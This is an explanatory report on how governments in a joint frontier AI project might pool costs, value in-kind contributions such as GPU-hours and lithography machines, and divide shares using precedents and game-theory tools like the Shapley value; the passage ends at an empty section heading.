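# How governments in a shared frontier AI project could divide work, access, influence and safety duties

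## What a shared frontier AI project is and what its partners must divide

In a shared frontier AI project, several governments, called partners, jointly pay for and oversee the building of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies may do most of the engineering, but the project still counts as shared because more than one state holds rights to what it produces. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation, uses nearly the same definition but with a more ambitious goal. That goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

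An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which specialised chips process large amounts of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model, which engineers call inference, or alter it with some further training. A partner that takes a copy of the weights has therefore, in effect, taken the product. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that protecting a model from theft essentially means keeping its weights secret. Training and running a model both use computing time, which is measured by how many chips a job occupies and for how many hours. The chips are housed in data centres, and a large group of them connected to work on one job is called a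 cluster.

### Why the costs can be pooled

The economic case for sharing a frontier AI project rests on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training costs the same however many people later use the model. The running cost grows with each country's users, and each country can cover its own share. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues make this argument in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo that an Oxford University research group published in November 2025. A companion article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running a model to printing copies.

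Suppose training a frontier model costs F and serving one country's users costs R. A country working alone pays F + R. In a shared project it pays sF + R, where s is its share of the training bill, so it saves (1 − s)F. Ten equal partners would each save 90% of F. But any split that covers the full bill produces the same total saving, so the argument for pooling doesn't determine who should pay what. It also assumes that each country would otherwise have trained its own frontier model. Most would instead have bought access from an American or Chinese company, and for them the comparison is between sF and the price and risk of buying. Training may also cost more than F in a project with many partners, if they build the same things twice or make decisions slowly.

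How big is F? Abecassis and colleagues projected the following figures in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The memo extrapolates from estimates for two models of the American developer xAI, multiplying training costs by 2.4 and cluster costs by 1.9 each year, in line with past growth. The training figures leave out staff pay. The two rows give the cost of one training run and one cluster, but a leading developer may undertake several in a year. A note to the figures repeats a warning that the underlying estimates are unreliable and adds that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

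Spending in 2026 suggests that the cluster forecast was far too low. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing a database from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic and Amazon, at $35 billion, about six times the forecast for that year's leading cluster. This figure is second-hand, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also puts the largest sites at tens of billions of dollars each. The forecast covers only hardware, while a site's total may include buildings and power, but these would have to make up more than four-fifths of the total to explain the gap. Even Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia exceeds the forecast, at $6.4 billion (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). It has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026).

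*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the broadest measure of spending. It counts over $515 billion of capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the first nine months of 2026, and company guidance of $720–740 billion for the year. Much of this money pays for serving customers, which a young government project would hardly do, so the totals don't show what such a project would have to spend. They also don't separate training from use, so they can't confirm or refute the forecast for training runs.

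The higher costs make it even less plausible that a mid-sized country could develop frontier AI alone. But they also weaken the Blueprint's argument that coordinated European and allied capacity would probably suffice for frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would probably take significantly more money. The Blueprint valued the EU's part of that capacity at a little over €20 billion, which is less than a single American site now costs.

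### The main designs

Proposals differ over who leads and how much the partners build in common.

- The US-led design, in Forethought's version, has the United States and eight allies own the project together and hire existing AI companies to do the development, on the pattern of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.
- A partnership of mid-sized economies, the Blueprint's design, leaves out the United States and China and pools computing, researchers and data in a few core facilities.
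- A "CERN for AI" borrows the name of the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva and would put publicly funded research into one joint civilian institution.
- An "Airbus for AI", which Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, model on the European aircraft maker, is a joint company that shares the expensive first stage of training and leaves national companies to adapt and deploy the models.

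The CERN label covers very different projects. Brundage uses it for a worldwide effort that would eventually lead the field, though he isn't sure he wants to keep the term. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European institution for research on trustworthy AI, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Tan and colleagues doubt that such research consortia can produce anything people will use, because the consortia have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital. The European Future AI Initiative looks closest to the CERN family. Seven states launched it as a non-profit laboratory on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

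### What partners receive and what they owe

A partner can receive several kinds of return for its money. Its workshare is the part of the project's paid work, including contracts, research posts and construction, that goes to its firms and institutes. A host state, which has the data centres or laboratory on its territory, gains jobs and tax revenue and has the machines within its physical reach. An access right entitles a partner to use the project's computing time, its models or their weights. An equity share is an ownership stake, which may carry a claim on revenue. Votes may be weighted by equity share or divided equally among the states.

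In exchange, partners contribute money or resources such as computing time or equipment. They must also keep secrets, which matters more than in many joint ventures because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. Some designs also require partners to halt rival training. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Partners also take on safety obligations, which are binding duties to test, secure, delay or withhold a model because of the harm it could do.

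These returns and duties conflict. Withholding a dangerous model denies every partner the access and revenue it paid for. Spreading the work over many countries pleases their governments but means that more people and sites handle the project's secrets.

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chip factories need to print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands joined the project, its government might put in little cash but promise that these machines would keep reaching the project's chip suppliers. The partners would then have to decide what share the Netherlands had earned.

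Dutch negotiators would argue for a large share, since the project gets no chips without ASML's machines. They also have a good outside option (what a partner could obtain if it left or never joined), because ASML has plenty of other customers. A finance ministry that had paid in billions would answer that chip makers already pay ASML full price for every machine, so the Netherlands has given up nothing. Both arguments are reasonable, and Forethought's plan reflects both. It makes the Netherlands a founding member because of its place in the chip supply chain, but ties equity and votes to investment, so the country's small investment would earn it a small stake.

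Compensating the Dutch in some other form would replace one problem with another. Giving them copies of the weights would add another place where the weights could leak. Giving them extra votes would let a government with little money at risk have a larger say over whether a model is safe to release. The duties are also uneven. The Netherlands has no frontier developer of its own, so a ban on outside training would affect it little, whereas France would have to restrain Mistral. And if the Dutch broke a safety rule, the project would find it hard to expel them, because it might lose the machines too.

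### Whether to build one at all

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier models has two bad options. It can buy American or Chinese models and risk a foreign government or company cutting off service or worsening the terms. Or it can limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Brundage and Forethought argue more from safety. Brundage argues that a single project with a long lead could slow down when something looked dangerous, which companies in a close race cannot easily do. Forethought adds that several governments would check one another, making it harder for any one of them to use AI to dominate the rest.

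The safety argument applies only to a project that is clearly ahead or has no rivals, though. A partnership of mid-sized economies that trailed the American companies would add a competitor to the race. Its advocates hope it would set a better example and draw researchers away from less careful developers. That is possible, but it is a much weaker safety benefit than having a lead.

Any joint project also faces objections. Forethought itself lists slow and possibly incompetent decision-making, harder information security, and more concentrated power than with well-regulated private companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any single member state. Governments also have cheaper options. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding, reciprocal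 public procurement, in which middle powers guarantee a market for one another's suppliers.

The most direct objection is the project's scale. Anton Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) after a US government order in June 2026 cut allied countries off from a leading American model. The paper estimates that a serious attempt by mid-sized democracies to reach the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion of that would buy some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost another $65 billion, largely because the project would have to hire researchers away from American companies and replace the shares they'd forfeit. Another $80 billion would go to electricity subsidies and similar payments to keep the support of voters and local industries. The rest would be spent mainly on rented computing,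 energy and buying existing AI firms.

Leicht says he is not a specialist in chips or data centres and claims only that his figure is the right order of magnitude. A rough check supports that claim. At New Carlisle's reported cost of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, 5–6 gigawatts would cost $160–190 billion. This is well below his figure, but he adds a premium for inexperience and for entering a crowded market, and chip prices vary. Even the lower estimate is several times the budget of the European "CERN for AI".

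Besides money, the project would need American-designed chips while building a rival to American AI, so Leicht proposes that the partners threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies if Washington blocks the chip sale. The Dutch contribution in the example above would then include putting the Netherlands' most valuable export business at risk, and that risk wouldn't appear in any budget.

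Leicht and the Blueprint disagree about the value of a project that falls short of the frontier. The Blueprint says the investment isn't all-or-nothing, since such a project would still leave behind skilled people, good data sets and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would fail as a response to dependence. If the United States withholds its best models, a second-best model won't be enough, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. That argument seems too simple, because the United States could also delay access or restrict it for some uses only, and a model a few months behind would then be worth something. But the Blueprint concedes Leicht's central point, that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the vulnerability it describes. Leicht doesn't expect governments to find the money. For now he favours negotiating access to American models, and he presents the plan partly as a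 test of whether talk of sovereignty is serious.

### The kinds of evidence

No group of governments is publicly known to run a frontier AI project with settled sharing rules, so the evidence is indirect. Written proposals offer opinions about what governments might accept, which can be very different from what governments would sign. Forethought describes its plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Formal bargaining models can show which shares would keep partners from leaving, but they depend on assumptions about what each partner could get elsewhere, and for AI those assumptions are mostly guesses.

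Older joint projects in space, nuclear energy, physics and defence provide the closest thing to direct evidence, because governments paid for them and argued over the returns. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A partner that leaves an AI project can keep using the model if it holds the weights, whereas a partner that leaves CERN can't take a copy of the particle accelerator. A frontier model may also lose its lead within months, before the partners' ministers have agreed on how to license it, while an aircraft design sells for decades.

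## Counting what each government contributes

Partners in a joint project can contribute cash or in-kind resources such as computing time, equipment or staff. Cash is easy to add up, but in-kind contributions must first be priced, and whoever sets the prices largely decides how much each partner appears to have contributed. Older international projects have mostly set contributions in one of three ways. Some charge members by national income, some fix shares by treaty and accept equipment as payment, and some let each government offer what it likes.

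### Charging by national income

CERN charges its members in proportion to net national income, averaged over recent years. If the members' budget is B and member i has average income Y_i, that member owes

c_i = B × Y_i / (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_n).

In 2022 Germany paid 20.3% of member states' contributions to CERN, the United Kingdom 14.2% and France 13.4%. CERN's Council, on which every member state sits, sets each member's share and can adjust it for a member in special circumstances.

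The formula needs only published statistics, and no member can enlarge its share by overvaluing its own machines. The laboratory gets mostly money, which it can spend on whatever it needs. But national income is a poor guide to what a country could bring to an AI project. The Netherlands matters because of ASML, and Finland has a small economy but hosts LUMI, a large public supercomputer.

CERN also receives contributions outside the formula. The United States, which has never been a member, signed a separate agreement in 1997 to contribute $531 million to building the Large Hadron Collider. An AI project that needed help from a non-member country would probably have to negotiate a similar agreement.

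A bigger difference between CERN and an AI project is how fast the budget would grow. CERN's formula sets each government's share of the budget but doesn't limit the total. Under the Blueprint's forecast for leading training runs, a partner with Germany's 20.3% share would owe about $100 million for one run in 2025 and $1.3 billion for one in 2028. Few finance ministries would accept such an open-ended commitment, so an AI project using CERN's formula would also need a spending cap.

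### Fixed shares paid in components

ITER is a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. Their treaty requires the European Union to cover about 45.5% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9.1% each. The partners provide roughly nine-tenths of their contributions as components and buildings.

To make the components comparable, the partners divided the reactor into packages and agreed on a credit value for each. They express the credits in a unit worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices, so that inflation and exchange rates don't change the partners' shares. A partner earns the credit by delivering the package, whatever it cost to make.

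If a partner agrees to build a set of magnets for a credit of €100 million and they end up costing €250 million, it pays the full amount but still gets €100 million of credit, so its share of the project doesn't grow. If it had built them for €80 million, it would have kept the saving. In 2010 EU governments capped Europe's spending on ITER's construction at €6.6 billion, more than twice the original estimate, but Europe's share stayed at five elevenths.

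This rule gives each partner a strong reason to control its costs and protects the others from overruns. But a partner whose part runs over budget may deliver it late, which delays everyone. And if the central team changes the design after the partners have agreed the credit, the partner building the part pays for the change, so it will tend to resist even changes the reactor needs. ITER's partners later set up a reserve fund to pay for such changes.

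In EU joint undertakings, which are research partnerships between the EU and industry, the other partners bear the risk of overspending instead. Under the rules reproduced by Eurlexa, an online copy of EU law, a private member's in-kind contribution to a research project equals its eligible costs minus what the joint undertaking and the participating states paid towards them. If auditors accepted the whole €250 million for the magnets, the builder would get €250 million of credit. Overspending would then increase a partner's share of the total and reduce the shares of partners who kept to their budgets.

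ITER's method would suit some parts of an AI project, such as a data centre building or a power line, because the host state can control what these cost. It would suit computing time less well, because an hour on today's chips loses value as soon as faster chips arrive, whereas a magnet that passes inspection will do the same job in twenty years. ITER's partners worry that a part will cost more than the credit they receive for it. Partners in an AI project would more often find that computing time was worth less than its credit by the time it was delivered, so they would have to revise the credits every year or so.

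### Voluntary subscription

With voluntary subscription, each government chooses an amount to contribute, s_i. The budget is the sum of these amounts, and each government's share is s_i divided by that sum. The European Space Agency funds most of its programmes this way, and its members subscribe partly because their firms get contracts in return. Voluntary schemes are easy to start because no government receives a bill it hasn't agreed to, but they also give each government a reason to wait for the others to pay. Intelsat instead tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites.

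An EU decision of December 2022 created the European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form for voluntary projects in computing and data. When the European Commission coordinates such a project, it first invites all member states to say whether they want to take part and what "financial or non-financial contribution" they propose. At least three states must join. The decision sets no formula or minimum for contributions and no method for pricing the non-financial ones.

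Only states that contribute can be full members of an EDIC, with voting rights. A state that contributes nothing may join as an observer without a vote. The decision leaves each consortium to set the number of votes per member in its statutes, so an EDIC could give its members equal votes or weight votes by contribution. The statutes also cover the duty to pay into the budget and the ownership of equipment, intellectual property and profits.

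Some rules apply to every EDIC. Companies and other bodies may become members, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute. A country outside the EU can join only if it already takes part in a relevant EU programme and the project needs its participation, which would complicate a partnership with Japan, for example. Members are liable for the consortium's debts only up to what they contributed, unless they choose to accept more liability.

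The value assigned to a contribution can matter years later, when a consortium closes. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded the Digital Commons EDIC, which supports shared public software and data infrastructure. Under its statutes, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025), members divide the remaining assets in proportion to their accumulated annual contributions if the consortium closes without a successor. If an AI consortium copied that clause and counted computing time as a contribution, a state whose time was overvalued would also receive too much of the equipment.

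### The European Future AI Initiative

The same four states, together with Finland, Luxembourg and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a pool of public computing capacity and private investment for a new research laboratory. The European Commission supports the initiative.

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Libnanews reports that private partners account for about €800 million of this over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Super Express, a Polish newspaper, attributes more than €800 million to these two companies alone. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls the billion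 "initial funding", which is misleading because the private contribution includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. The founders haven't disclosed how much each company is contributing or how much cash the laboratory will receive.

The seven governments are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. The governments would reserve this time on public machines rather than build a new data centre for the laboratory.

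The plan has two legal layers, an EDIC and a laboratory that the EDIC would own. The EDIC, which more states could join, would pool computing time from the member states and from machines that the EU helps to fund. The laboratory, a non-profit European company, would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs is to help choose the laboratory's leadership, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources.

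The EDIC rules guarantee the states a majority in the consortium but don't govern the company's board, so they leave open how much influence AMD or Schwarz Digits would have over the laboratory's daily decisions.

According to Libnanews, the launch document doesn't state how many hours each country will supply or at which sites, and it sets no licences for the laboratory's results, models or weights. The founders want open science and hope for spin-off companies, but they haven't explained how the two fit together. Neither Libnanews nor Super Express mentions any safety obligation, such as a duty to test a model before release. The founders expect to announce more contributors when operations begin in the second quarter of 2027.

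It isn't clear how much the governments are contributing compared with the companies, because the published figures don't show whether the €1 billion includes the public computing time. If it does, and if the total is only slightly above €1 billion, then 500 million hours over five years account for about €200 million, or €0.40 an hour. The table shows how the governments' contribution changes with the hourly price if the private contribution stays at €800 million. The higher prices are illustrative.

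| Price of a GPU-hour | Value of 500 million hours | Governments' part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| €0.40 | €0.2 billion | 20% |
| €1 | €0.5 billion | 38% |
| €2 | €1.0 billion | 56% |
| €3 | €1.5 billion | 65% |

A government that already owns a machine might count only electricity and staff, which gives a low figure. A finance ministry that wanted more credit could use the price a cloud company would charge. The same machines running for the same number of hours would make the government a junior partner under the first method and a senior partner under the second. The private €800 million has the same problem, since AMD could value its computing time at what it cost AMD or at what customers pay.

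The amount of computing is easier to judge. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop for a year. That is less than half the number of chips planned for the smallest "gigafactory" the EU hopes to support. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* describes plans for seven of these large AI data centres, four with 25,000–75,000 chips each and three with 40,000–100,000.

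The leading companies operate on a still larger scale. If the New Carlisle site had the same ratio of chips to power as Leicht's plan, it would hold around 600,000 chips. EFAI's 11,400 would be about 2% of that. The comparison is rough because chips differ in size and speed, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

EFAI is a research laboratory and not yet a frontier developer. The Centre for Future Generations, citing Epoch AI, expects that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and EFAI's billion has to last several years. Its research plans also differ from a frontier company's, and include new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research, and models that predict how a physical scene changes after an action. The founders chose work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for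 most investors.

Still, 100 million hours a year would be a lot for a research laboratory. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was close to the frontier in 2024. EFAI could in principle train three such models a year, if the chips were comparable to Meta's and all in one place.

### What an hour of computing is worth

Those two conditions make a promise in GPU-hours hard to value. The first concerns the chip. LUMI-AI, the planned successor to Finland's LUMI, should have ten times the current machine's AI capacity but less than twice its capacity for conventional scientific computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026). If that holds, all of LUMI-AI would do as much AI work in a tenth of a year as all of LUMI does in a full year.

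Even within the same generation, how many of one chip match one of another depends on the type of calculation. *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026) compares AMD's MI430X, the chip in LUMI-AI, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. In 64-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers very precisely and suits physical simulation, the AMD chip has a peak speed of 288 trillion operations a second, compared with 33 trillion for Nvidia's. In 4-bit arithmetic, a much less precise but faster format used to run trained AI models, Nvidia's chip peaks at 50,000 trillion operations a second and AMD's at 9,200 trillion.

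One hour on the AMD chip is therefore worth almost nine Nvidia hours for the first kind of work and less than a fifth of an Nvidia hour for the second. These ratios compare peak speeds, and training mostly uses formats between the two extremes, so neither ratio applies to a typical training run. EFAI plans both simulation and AI research but hasn't chosen its first projects, so nobody can yet calculate which country's hours are worth more to it.

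The second condition is how many chips can work together. In a common form of large-scale training, each chip processes a different portion of the data. The chips then exchange their proposed corrections to the weights and combine them before the next step, which happens many thousands of times in one run. Special networks make this exchange fast inside a good cluster, but it is much slower between distant sites, leaving expensive chips idle while they wait for data. Researchers have developed training methods that need fewer exchanges, but engineers still generally prefer a single large site for a demanding run.

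If the seven EFAI states each supplied an equal share of the GPU-hours over a year, each site would need only about 1,600 GPUs. If one site supplied them all in three months, it would need about 46,000. The total GPU-hours are the same, but only the second arrangement could support a very large training run. The host would have to turn away its other users for those three months.

The partners could adjust for both conditions by counting effective hours:

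effective hours = h × g × u.

A partner's effective hours are h × g × u, where h is the number of chip-hours it supplies, g is the chips' speed on the project's kind of work relative to an agreed reference chip, and u is the fraction of that speed the chips keep when they work together on one job. For example, one partner might offer 20 million hours on new chips in a single cluster, with g = 1 and u = 0.9, while another offers 40 million hours on older chips in several small machines, with g = 0.3 and u = 0.5. The second partner supplies two-thirds of the raw hours but only a quarter of the effective hours, or 6 million out of 24 million.

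The partners could measure g and u by running the same test job on every machine, but they would have to agree on the job. A large training run favours big clusters. Older machines would score much better on hundreds of small experiments, which a research laboratory also needs, because these barely depend on u. The partners would also have to repeat the test as chips improved. If new chips doubled in speed every two years, an hour on a four-year-old chip would be worth a quarter of an hour on a new one, and a five-year promise in raw hours would lose much of its value before it ended.

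They would also have to decide who gets credit for a shared supercomputer's hours. LUMI-AI will be in Finland, but the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers, will own it and pays half of its €387.8 million contract. Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half as a consortium. Of these countries, only Finland and Poland are founders of EFAI. If the laboratory used LUMI-AI, Finland couldn't fairly claim all the hours, and part of the credit would belong to countries that haven't joined.

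Antena 3 reports that public money shouldn't exceed 35% of the investment in a gigafactory, so a government that backs one may have little of the site's computing time to contribute.

### Electricity, chips, researchers, data and security

Electricity has a market price, but that price differs by country and covers only part of what a host state provides. At the ratio in Leicht's plan, 11,400 GPUs would draw about 20 megawatts, or roughly 180 gigawatt-hours a year. That would cost €9 million at €50 per megawatt-hour and €27 million at €150. If the project credited each host's actual bill, the country with the most expensive power would get the most credit for the same amount of electricity. A common price would be fairer and encourage the partners to build where power is cheap.

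Electricity prices don't include the value of having a large grid connection ready now, though, when a new one can take years. Hosting also has benefits. LUMI-AI's waste heat will warm homes in the town of Kajaani, and a strict accountant would subtract its value from Finland's contribution.

Chips have prices too, but a buyer also needs an early delivery date and, for American chips, permission to import them. The Decoder's article *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. A government that got the project its chips six months early would have contributed something valuable even if it paid for none of them. The project could credit it with the cost of renting similar capacity for those six months, if any was available.

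Chip-making equipment is even harder to count, because the project never buys it. The Dutch government could ask for credit for a whole ASML machine in a chip factory, for the part of the machine's output that reaches the project, or for the sales ASML would lose if partners used its exports as a threat. The first figure is far too high, the second requires confidential data from the factory, and the third requires a forecast about a trade dispute.

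Valuing researchers by salary would produce strange results. The project might hire one researcher away from an American company at the high price Leicht expects, while a government lends it an equally able university researcher on an ordinary public salary. Crediting the government with that salary would badly undervalue the loan, but crediting it with the market rate would let it claim a large sum it never paid.

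People are also harder to assign to countries than machines are. EFAI's advisory committee includes Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, although Switzerland isn't a founder. The committee's researchers and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity. Someone lent by a government can also resign, for example to take a job in California, and the government then loses that person's contribution.

Data has no standard price, because its value depends on what the project already has. A hundred thousand medical scans may be very useful to a model trained on none and nearly worthless to one trained on ten million. The project could test this by training two small models, one with the new data and one without, and comparing their errors. But the project would need the data to run the test, and a partner that has handed over its data has lost most of its bargaining power. Small models may also benefit from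 different data than large ones do. A government that offers health or tax records also has to consider privacy law and public trust, which tests of model quality don't measure.

Nobody can observe the thefts that security spending prevents. Its benefit also depends on what the other partners do. If three sites hold copies of the weights, a thief will target the least protected one, so a partner that spends another €100 million on guards and hardened computers at the best-protected site hardly makes the weights safer. Crediting that €100 million as a contribution would reward spending that did little good.

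The partners would do better to leave security out of the contribution account and make it a condition for hosting. Any site with a copy of the weights would have to meet the same standard, paid for by the host or from the common budget. Poorer partners could object that only rich countries could then afford to host, but paying from the common budget would mostly resolve this. The partners would still need someone to inspect the sites, and some governments would resist letting foreign inspectors into a national computing centre.

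## What share each partner could claim

Even if the partners agreed on the value of every contribution, they would still have to decide how to divide what the project produces. They could divide it in proportion to contributions, as companies divide profits among shareholders. They could give every state an equal share, on the ground that states are equal in law. They could divide it by population, or by need, giving more to countries with few other ways to get advanced AI. Or each partner could take whatever its bargaining power allows.

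Abecassis and colleagues lean towards the first principle. They suggest that members receive licensing rights and access in proportion to the money, computing, data or staff they contribute, though they also mention arrangements in which all members share the licensing rights.

Applying the first three principles takes little more than a list of contributions or a census. Bargaining power is harder to measure because it depends on what each group of partners could do without the others. The Shapley value and the core are two standard ways to work out shares from what each group could do. Both come from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of such groups.

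### Three partners and one model

Suppose partners A, B and C hold 6, 3 and 2 units of computing. A frontier model takes 8 units to train and is worth 1, and a model trained with fewer units is worth nothing. *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) studied all-or-nothing games of this kind. A and B can build the model together with 9 units, and A and C can with 8, but B and C have only 5.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Imagine that the partners join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. A partner's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

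share of i = average of [v(P and i) − v(P)].

Here P is the group that joined before partner i, and v is the amount a group can be sure of obtaining by itself.

Three partners can join in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds nothing, since its 6 units alone aren't enough. In the other four, A's arrival makes the model possible. B makes it possible only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The shares are therefore 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

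The Shapley value gives B the same share as C, although B has 50% more computing, because B's extra unit never changes what any group of partners can achieve. Dividing shares by contribution would reward B for that unit and give every partner a reason to offer computing the project doesn't need. The Shapley value removes that incentive, but it also gives no credit for spare capacity, which would be useful in a real project when chips fail.

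Why should governments accept this formula? Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- The shares use up the whole gain.
- Two partners who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A partner who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Dividing two gains separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing them together.

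A minister could defend the first three conditions in parliament. The fourth is mainly a mathematical convenience, as Serrano says, but the result doesn't depend on it, because another proof replaces the last two conditions with the requirement that a partner's share depend only on what it adds to each group.

The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. A and B can build the model without C, so together they must get at least 1. The same is true of A and C. Since there is only 1 to divide, B and C must each get nothing, and the only division in the core gives A everything.

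Under the Shapley shares, A and B together hold 5/6, so they could drop C, build the model anyway and split C's 1/6. C could then offer to replace B for a smaller share. The two small partners would keep underbidding each other until neither had any share left.

The table compares the results, assuming for the population row that the partners have 20, 60 and 20 million people.

| Way of dividing | A | B | C |
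|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Population | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Core | 100% | 0% | 0% |

B and C could get more than nothing, though, by agreeing to join together or not at all. A would then need the pair as much as the pair needed A, and an even split between A and the pair would give B and C a quarter each. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a similar tactic, in which sellers of an oversupplied good withdraw some of it to raise the price. The pact is fragile, because A could offer B 0.4 to break it and still keep 0.6. But small partners who trusted each other could do much better than the core predicts.

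The core can also be empty. If three partners hold 4 units each and the model needs 8, any two of them can build it, so every pair must get at least 1. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each partner twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. The Shapley shares are equal thirds, which look fair here, but two partners could leave and take half each. The third could then offer one of them 0.6 to come back.

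The more realistic result depends partly on how the governments negotiate. In one procedure Serrano describes, a randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone and risks exclusion if anyone refuses. Under some assumptions about the players' strategies, the expected result is the Shapley value. In another procedure, any player can propose a deal to any subgroup at any time, and the subgroup can leave with it. This procedure leads to the core when the core isn't empty. A treaty conference of all the founders resembles the first procedure. Private talks between pairs of governments resemble the second and would favour A.

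### When the frontier gets more expensive

Now keep the partners' computing fixed and change the number of units a frontier model needs.

| Units needed | A's Shapley share | B's | C's | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | A gets everything |
| 7 or 8 | 67% | 17% | 17% | A gets everything |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Any split between A and B |
| 10 or 11 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any split among the three |
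| 12 or more | – | – | – | No model to divide |

If the project needs 10 units, it needs all three partners. C's 2 units are then worth as much as A's 6, because the project fails if either partner leaves. Rising costs therefore tend to weaken the largest partner, because it can no longer choose among the smaller ones.

The shares change abruptly. C gets a sixth of the value when the model needs 8 units, nothing when it needs 9, and a third when it needs 10. Nobody knows in advance exactly how much computing a frontier model will take, so A's experts would have an incentive to say 8 and C's to say 10. The partners would argue over the estimate as they would over the price of a GPU-hour.

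Costs could also outgrow the partnership quickly. Suppose the units stand for money, and the requirement starts at 8 and grows 2.4-fold a year, the Blueprint's rate for training runs. It would pass 9, the most A and B can supply together, after about seven weeks, and the partners' combined 11 in less than five months. C would be indispensable only between those two points, a period of less than three months, unless the partners kept adding resources. If they all increased their resources at the same rate as the requirement, their Shapley shares wouldn't change. The effect therefore depends on whether costs grow faster than the partners' combined resources.

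### A supplier nobody can replace

In one of Shapley's 1967 examples, one person has a left glove, two people have a right glove each, and only a pair is worth anything. The person with the left glove gets 0.667 of the pair's value and the others get 0.167 each, the same shares as A, B and C. If eight people each had a right glove, the person with the left glove would get 0.889.

A government in the Netherlands' position might see itself as the holder of the left glove because of ASML. But a project needs more than one funder. Another of Shapley's examples, about a landowner and the peasants who work the land, shows how to allow for this. If one supplier is indispensable and the project also needs any k of n equal funders, the supplier's share is

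(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

With eight funders, the supplier gets 89% if the project needs only one of them, 56% if it needs four and 11% if it needs all eight. The supplier's share is largest when the funders can replace one another, and it falls as frontier AI development gets more expensive and the project needs more of them.

Even these figures probably overstate the share the Dutch could claim. Shapley's calculation assumes that carrying out a threat does almost no harm to the party making it. If the Dutch withheld lithography machines, ASML would lose sales, and the machines already in chip factories would keep working for a while, so the other partners might reasonably doubt that the Dutch government would do it. Shapley mentions a modified calculation for threats that also harm the party making them, but it would require an estimate of how much damage each side could bear.

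### What a partner could get elsewhere

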